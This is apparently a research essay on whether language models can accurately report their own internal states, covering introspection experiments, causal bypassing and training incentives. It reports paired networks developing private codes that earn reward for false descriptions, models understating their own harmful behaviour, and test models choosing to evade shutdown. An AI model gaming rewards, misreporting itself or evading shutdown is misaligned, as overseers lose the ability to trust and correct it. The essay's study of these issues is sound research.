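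The two networks can also develop a private code. For instance, the verbaliser might write "the passage mentions a river" whenever a text is in French, and the reconstructor would learn what this meant, so a false description would earn a high reward. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), pairs of networks consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on differed from the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points, and two natural changes to the training didn't fix this. Starting from Claude's summaries is supposed to prevent private codes, but later training rewards only reconstruction.

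A better test asks for something the model can't state even when given the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 different wordings to check that this was not easy to state from the essay.

A reader's success shows that the activations contain the information and that a trained network can put it into words. It doesn't show that the original model can report the information itself. This is true even if the reader starts as a copy of the model, because the copy is then trained extensively to read vectors that the original never receives as input. The same applies to the trained copies that explained features, although the questions about hints are closer to ordinary self-report. With an introspection adapter, the fine-tuned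 model produces the report itself, but the adapter alters the model to make it do so.

### Reports that bypass the state

Suppose training makes a model prefer risky lotteries and, separately, makes it say "I like risk". The report is accurate, and it would have been different after different training, but the preference itself played no part in it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name:

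| | Causes of the report |
|---|---|
| Introspection | intervention → internal state → report |
| Causal bypassing | intervention → report, with the internal state changing separately |

They compare it to a person who correctly says they are using a certain mental shortcut, but only because they have read that people generally use it. That person could be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, where they may be thinking differently.

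Morris and Plunkett first thought that Lindsey's yes-or-no question avoided the problem. A commenter disagreed, comparing the model to a playwright who has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" into a scene. To win, the playwright has a patient in a brain-stimulation experiment say "yes, I see an aardvark". Lindsey responded to this objection with a version that let the model discuss any concept. Another commenter suggested a harder test, in which the prompt says that some trials contain a thought about one concept, but the researchers inject a different one. A model that says "yes" only as a way to bring up the injected concept would then be less likely to say it.

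A model can also base its self-report on the prompt instead of its internal state. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) kept an intervention fixed in three open models and changed only the worked examples in the prompt. The models' reports, which were supposed to describe the intervention, switched from one mechanism to another.

Training can make this worse if the text usually reveals the answer. Suppose a cue in the text agrees with an internal signal 95 per cent of the time. A model that reports the cue will be right 95 per cent of the time, so using the signal would improve its accuracy only a little. If researchers set the signal at random on half the trials, the cue will be right on only 72.5 per cent of trials (half of 95 plus half of 50), and training will favour a model that uses the signal.

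Tang and colleagues tested training of this general kind in *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (2026). According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, accurate reports can depend on information that is merely correlated with the signal, and training on interventions reduces that dependence. Since the training may not remove it entirely, a trained reporter would still need testing on cases where the signal and the correlated information conflict.

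The training experiments differ in how well they guard against bypassing. Hahami and colleagues moved the vector from one sentence to another without changing the text, so their models must have used the activations. The evidence is weaker for adapters, because some AuditBench models acquired their behaviours from synthetic documents. Those documents may state the behaviour outright, so the adapter could be getting the model to repeat a sentence it remembers.

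The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained may also have stored a separate description of each character's weights. Researchers could run Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of choosing and reporting before and after training on reports, to see whether better reports come from the preference that drives the choices or from a second copy of it.

### Rewarding a description that another model can use

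All these methods need someone to know the right answer. A commenter on the experiment with Hot Square Capture and table lookup proposed a training method that doesn't. It adapts the test in which a fresh copy of a model follows a trained copy's description of a rule. The trained copy is the teacher, the fresh copy is the student, and the teacher's reward is the improvement in the student's agreement with it. If the student picks the same colour as the teacher 20 per cent of the time without help and 90 per cent of the time after reading "subtract the smaller number from the larger", the reward is 0.7. The teacher would practise on some tasks, then describe others for which it had never received this reward. Success on those would suggest that it had learned a general skill of describing what it does. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

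If the teacher can see the case that the student has to solve, it can give away the answer by writing "I will output green", and the student will agree with it perfectly without learning anything about subtraction. To prevent this, Biddulph suggested making the teacher write a single set of instructions for all cases before it sees any of them. One of the researchers behind the original experiment liked the idea but saw another difficulty. If a model can't describe the task at all at first, none of its descriptions will earn a reward, and reinforcement learning will have nothing to strengthen.

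Even with fixed instructions, the teacher could list memorised examples instead of stating a rule, so the test cases would have to be new. A student made from the same model might also respond to patterns in the wording that mean nothing to a person. The commenter suggested using a different model as the student, and having people try to follow the instructions would also help. A private code should be harder to develop when the student's weights are fixed than when a verbaliser and reconstructor train together.

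The larger problem is that instructions can work even if the teacher doesn't follow them, so Haiku's false account of its sum would earn the full reward. To reward a true account of the teacher's method, researchers would have to choose tasks on which different methods give different answers, such as sums where the teacher makes characteristic mistakes. The teacher would then help the student reproduce those mistakes by describing its own shortcut, but not by reciting the school method.

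## Why reports lag behind prompts: competing explanations

Models follow written instructions far better than they describe what they computed, and training has narrowed that gap much more for some kinds of report than for others. The gap has three main possible explanations. Training text may contain too few true descriptions of a network's workings. Training may reward the answer a person would write, regardless of what the network did. Or most processing may never reach a form the model can put into words. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what further training should fix.

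### Too few true descriptions in the text

Written text is full of requests followed by something that meets them, such as exam questions with their answers and code comments with the code they describe. According to the LessWrong comment that paired text-to-thought with thought-to-text, people also pass on skills largely through words, so a network can't imitate human writing well without learning to turn words into suitable processing. Post-training then provides much more practice. For example, one published fine-tuning dataset contains 2.15 million conversations.

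Thought-to-text has no comparable supply of training data. People have written a great deal about their own thinking, but that writing describes human minds. Accurate descriptions of a language model's computation come mostly from recent interpretability research and cover only a few behaviours in a few models.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock phrases in the training text of two families of open models. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older collection that predates most chatbot text. It occurs about 730 times in Dolma, a newer collection of 2.6 trillion tokens, and about 1,700 times in the sample conversations used for fine-tuning, which total only 0.65 billion tokens.

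This supports the corpus explanation only indirectly, because the phrase usually introduces a disclaimer and nobody seems to have counted accurate descriptions of a network's computation. But if text in which an AI speaks for itself is so rare on the web, accurate reports by an AI must be even rarer.

If missing examples are the main problem, a modest number of true reports should help, and the benefit should spread to other kinds of report. Some models trained to report on themselves did learn quickly, in one case by adding a single fixed vector, but the benefit has spread much less. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Training on rates of behaviour improved the models' estimates when they saw only a description of the situation, but not when they saw the exact test questions. Training on single prompts didn't improve their predictions of general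 tendencies.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found a similar gap between the chain of thought and the final answer within a single response. It trained a model to acknowledge in its chain of thought when a user's suggestion had influenced its answer. The model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases where the suggestion mattered and cases where it didn't, was 0.74 in its chain of thought but 0.50, or chance, in its final answer.

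These training sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, so a larger and more varied set might work better. However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that the training method also matters, because a model learned to recognise planted thoughts through preference training but not through imitation, even though both used the same kind of material.

Naphade and colleagues also got some correct self-predictions without showing the model any examples of self-prediction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its answers. The model could then correctly answer some questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" But the researchers restricted these answers to the 50 words it had learned to produce. Training may also have simply linked each prompt to its word, making that word likely in any answer about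 the prompt.

More text about neural networks would not be enough to teach a model to introspect. An introspective report has to change when the model's state changes, but text collected before training is fixed. If articles about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers enter a later model's training text, that model may repeat their description when asked how it adds. The answer might be true, but the model's own computation would not have caused it. The missing examples would have to pair a network's own states with the right words, so someone would have to produce them for that network.

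### Rewarding the answer a person would write

A base model learns by lowering its cross-entropy loss, which is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next:

loss = −log q(next token in the text)

Here q is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the training text contains many explanations of how someone added two numbers. The school method appears in 95 per cent of them, the network's own method in 1 per cent, and something else in the remaining 4 per cent. If we treat each explanation as a single token, then

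average loss = −0.95 log q(school) − 0.01 log q(own) − 0.04 log q(other)

Compare a model that copies these proportions with one that usually describes its own method:

| Explanation | Share of the texts | Model that copies the texts | Model that describes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Network's own method | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| Something else | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Average loss | | 0.22 | 2.97 |

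The more truthful model has a loss about 13 times as high. We can also calculate how strongly training would correct it. For each explanation, with p as its share of the texts,

change in loss per unit of score = q − p

For the explanation that describes the network's own method, this is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so training lowers its score until its probability is back at 1 per cent. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network really adds, so the same explanations would have the same loss if the network used another method.

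A real prompt also shows who is speaking, so the relevant texts are those in which an AI answers. But people wrote many of these texts too, in fiction or when imagining what a machine would say.

When someone asks a base model about its thinking, training rewards a simulation of a person introspecting, which the LessWrong comment calls "introspection faking". On this account, pretraining not only fails to teach accurate introspection but also discourages it, though only where the network and the person work differently.

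GradientDissenter, a LessWrong author, extends the argument to post-training in *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to reproduce text, and when a prompt calls for introspection, the target is almost always what the AI in the training text would say. So even a model that could introspect might learn never to do so when asked.

Preference training doesn't correct this, because the people comparing two responses can't see the model's internal states. Šekrst points out that if a model denies having a state it does have, and annotators prefer the denial, nothing in the process will reveal that the denial is false. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, fine-tuning raised the probability that it would complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" from 0.1 to 25 per cent. Preference training barely changed that figure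 but cut the rate at which the model claimed an inner life when asked directly from 25.2 to 12.4 per cent.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examined denials of consciousness in 115 models and suggests that the denials may be a form of sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. On this view, models learn to deny consciousness because their developers reward them for it.

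Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers might instead encourage introspection. GradientDissenter suggests a model could learn to recognise that it doesn't know something, say so in its chain of thought and avoid inventing an answer. Shiller was doubtful in an earlier essay on LessWrong. He thinks judging uncertainty requires much less than introspection, and that a model can notice a failing line of argument by reading it, as it would with anyone else's text.

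Shiller also asks why a model that could introspect would attribute what it found to the assistant. Your own introspection is little help in predicting how a stranger on Reddit will finish the sentence "When I try to examine my visual perception, I", because the stranger is the one speaking. Most of a model's training text also consists of other people's words, and a conversation between a user and an assistant looks much the same. The model may therefore treat the assistant as one more character whose lines it has to predict.

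Even accurate self-descriptions could be produced without self-examination. A model writing dialogue for Spider-Man can use what it knows about him to make his account of his values match his choices. Models that call themselves risk-seeking after training on risky choices could be doing the same.

### Errors, characters and hidden signals

If models imitate human self-descriptions, their errors should sound human, and they often do. Haiku said it carried the one, and Gemini said it had read its poem aloud. Comșa and Shanahan also found that Gemini sometimes confused its sampling temperature with body temperature and so denied having one. When Šekrst asked the post-trained OLMo 2 model to write diary entries as itself, 24 of the 25 described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs in the park. This model has only about a billion parameters and has had far less post-training than leading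 assistants, so the result may not hold for them.

The imitation explanation also predicts that self-descriptions will change with the character the model is playing. The same OLMo model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Without the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is, it referred to itself as an AI in 5.2 per cent of continuations, down from 33.8 per cent.

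Reports of planted thoughts depend less on the character the model plays. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma 3 27B detected planted thoughts most often in its usual assistant role. It still detected some, with no false alarms, when the researchers swapped or removed the user and assistant roles. But when they turned the exchange into a story or a conversation between Alice and Bob, the model began to confabulate. So the role affects how reliable the reports are, but the ability isn't limited to the assistant role.

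The imitation account also predicts that models will hold information they don't report. This fits what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw in Qwen, where a leaning towards "yes" faded in the final layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* concludes that models process information about an internal state and then regulate whether it appears in the answer. But the models' denials more likely come from post-training than from human text, since people don't usually deny having thoughts and the base version of Gemma doesn't answer "no" by default.

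Blandfort and Pawar found a further sign that training affects what models say about themselves. Their models gave estimates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On one test of dangerous behaviour, models almost uniformly denied it when asked about any named model, but gave more varied and informative answers about AI agents in general. Removing the bias revealed knowledge about AI assistants in general, but little about the models themselves.

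The models' errors on Hot Square Capture, an invented board game, are harder to explain by imitation. Nobody had written about the game, so the models had no popular human explanation to repeat in place of the true one, but they still got the rules wrong. Imitation can explain why they answered in the style of a person explaining rules, but not why they failed to state the right ones, unless their habit of inventing explanations is so strong that it overrides the true explanation even when there is nothing to copy.

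### Processing that never reaches words

The first argument for limited access is that a transformer's later layers can't affect earlier ones in the same forward pass. Attention only partly makes up for this, because it gives each layer access only to what the same layer received at earlier positions. Later passes can therefore use the results of the last few layers only in their own last few layers, when few layers remain to turn those results into an answer.

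Shiller uses this to explain why a model would have difficulty introspecting on its temperature, which would require comparing the tokens in the text with the probabilities it had assigned them. Those probabilities become precise only near the end of the network, when the next word is already largely determined.

A model also can't describe itself completely, because each layer passes on only one vector per position. That vector can't hold both a full record of the work in every earlier layer and everything the model needs for its task.

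Introspection is still possible within these limits, because information can move up through the layers and across to later positions in many different orders. There are tens of millions of routes from one position to another ten tokens later and twenty layers higher. The architecture therefore allows the network to pass on a great deal about its earlier processing, but training may not reward it for doing so. The line-wrapping case fits this explanation, since the model broke its lines at about the right column while its J-space showed no count of the characters.

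If models fail to report their states mainly because they lack access to them, they should keep failing even when training supplies and rewards the right answers. The evidence from planted states mostly goes against this. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave a model a pain state that changed its behaviour and could still be decoded where its answer formed. Before training, asking about the state produced no more reports than matched controls did, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

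However, extensive training may create access that wasn't there before. Success with one fixed vector is better evidence that the access already existed.

The lag is harder to fix when models report their tendencies across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar taught models to predict some of their own rates of behaviour, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the models partly described what they used to do. The obstacle may be access, since no single forward pass contains a rate. The researchers suggest that a system could instead look up a record of its past behaviour. This might make its statements accurate, but the system would know about itself much as an outside observer with the same record would.

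It is still unclear whether models can learn to report how they calculate, because nobody appears to have trained a model on traced accounts of how it does arithmetic and then tested whether it can explain a different kind of calculation. If the model failed that test, it would be much stronger evidence that models have limited access to their own calculations than the single explanation Haiku gave without such training.

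### Are people so different?

Children also learn to describe themselves from other people's words. A toddler hears others say "I'm angry" long before saying it, and has to connect the word with the toddler's own feeling. If children can do this, learning from text about others doesn't by itself prevent accurate self-report.

But a child learning words for feelings has help that a language model lacks. The child has the feeling before learning the word, and adults, who have similar feelings, can see signs of it such as clenched fists and name it. A child told that hunger is delightful is unlikely to agree, but a model trained on enough text in which AIs love being switched off would probably say that it loves this too.

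Šekrst accepts that people learn all their talk about feelings but doesn't think this discredits it. Human reports count as evidence because we have independent reasons to think they depend on inner states. For instance, the reports change with the strength of a stimulus, and they can stop matching the inner state after brain damage. Šekrst would accept the same kind of evidence from a machine, and regards Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts as a genuine, though unreliable and narrow, example.

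Another reply is that models no longer learn only from other people's text. In reinforcement learning they also train on their own outputs, and the reward depends on something outside the text, such as whether a program runs. Suppose a model stuck on a failing test writes that it is frustrated and then tends to throw away its work. If one internal state predicts both the word and the behaviour, the model may have learned to use "frustrated" somewhat as a child does. Researchers could look for such a state with a probe. The feedback on self-descriptions is weak, however, because a false one lowers the reward only if it makes the program worse.

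People may also observe less of their own minds than they think. Comșa and Shanahan draw on accounts in which we understand ourselves with the same theory of mind we use for others, by interpreting our recent behaviour or simulating what we would do. Their causal definition of introspection allows for such inference, and they add that being good at mimicking introspection doesn't rule out actually introspecting.

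If this is right, people and models may both explain themselves by applying a general theory of how people think, which is more likely to fit people. Haiku, for example, applied a theory of human arithmetic to its own addition, which works differently.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, thinks this leaves out an important difference. When you introspect and judge that you are in pain, you can't be right about the pain but wrong about whose it is. A model that works out its temperature from a passage of text could do the same with another system's text. This is a good objection to the temperature case, but a weaker one to the case of planted concepts, because the text is the same with or without them.

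### Where the explanations overlap

GradientDissenter gives the example of asking a model how many tokens a sentence contains. Models usually get this wrong, although the number seems an obvious feature of their input. Training text rarely states token counts, so the failure could come from a lack of examples. People don't read in tokens, so imitating them wouldn't help either.

The number may also be hard to access. An attention head takes a weighted average of the values at earlier positions:

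head's output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

If every token has the value 1, attention's weighted average is 1 whether there are 5 tokens or 50. Adding a starting token with the value 0 and weighting the tokens equally gives n/(n + 1) for n original tokens, which depends on the count. But this is 0.9804 for 50 tokens and 0.9808 for 51, so an exact count is hard to read from it. Shiller adds that it makes sense for attention to focus on the last token of a word, where the meaning becomes clear, and skip the tokens before it. Since training can teach models to count tokens at least roughly, limited access can't be the whole explanation.

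The causes also affect one another. Next-token training rewards copying, and the corpus determines what there is to copy, so new text would change what the model imitates. If training doesn't reward true reports, it doesn't push a network to carry information about its processing to the layers where reports form. Limited access could then result partly from the other two problems, and improvement after training would fit all three explanations.

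Varying the training text would help separate these explanations, but no published study seems to have done this and then measured how accurate a model's self-reports are. Šekrst compared model families trained on the Pile and on Dolma, expecting the newer text, Dolma, to teach the base model the standard AI disclaimer. It didn't, and the models' answers changed with fine-tuning instead. But the two families also differ in other ways, and the study didn't establish whether what the models said was true.

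Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to the experiment we would need. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as evading shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with most discussion of AI filtered out chose it 31 per cent of the time. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text, reduced the rate to 9 per cent. The benefit extended to scenarios the added documents didn't cover, and much of it survived post-training.

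Training on text about AI can change how a model behaves, but Tice and colleagues didn't test whether their models could describe their own processing. A follow-up could train one model on ordinary text, a second on text without human explanations of mental arithmetic, and a third on text with many true descriptions of how similar networks compute. Each of their full training runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, but changing only the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so the follow-up may be possible with less compute.

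If imitation is the main problem, removing the human explanations should make the model less likely to report that it carried the one, although it might still invent another method. If the main problem is a shortage of examples, the added descriptions should also improve reports about kinds of processing they don't mention. Researchers would then have to alter the network's computation and check that its reports change accordingly, because it might only have learned to produce more plausible descriptions. If access is the main problem, neither change to the text should help much with processing that never reaches the layers where reports form.
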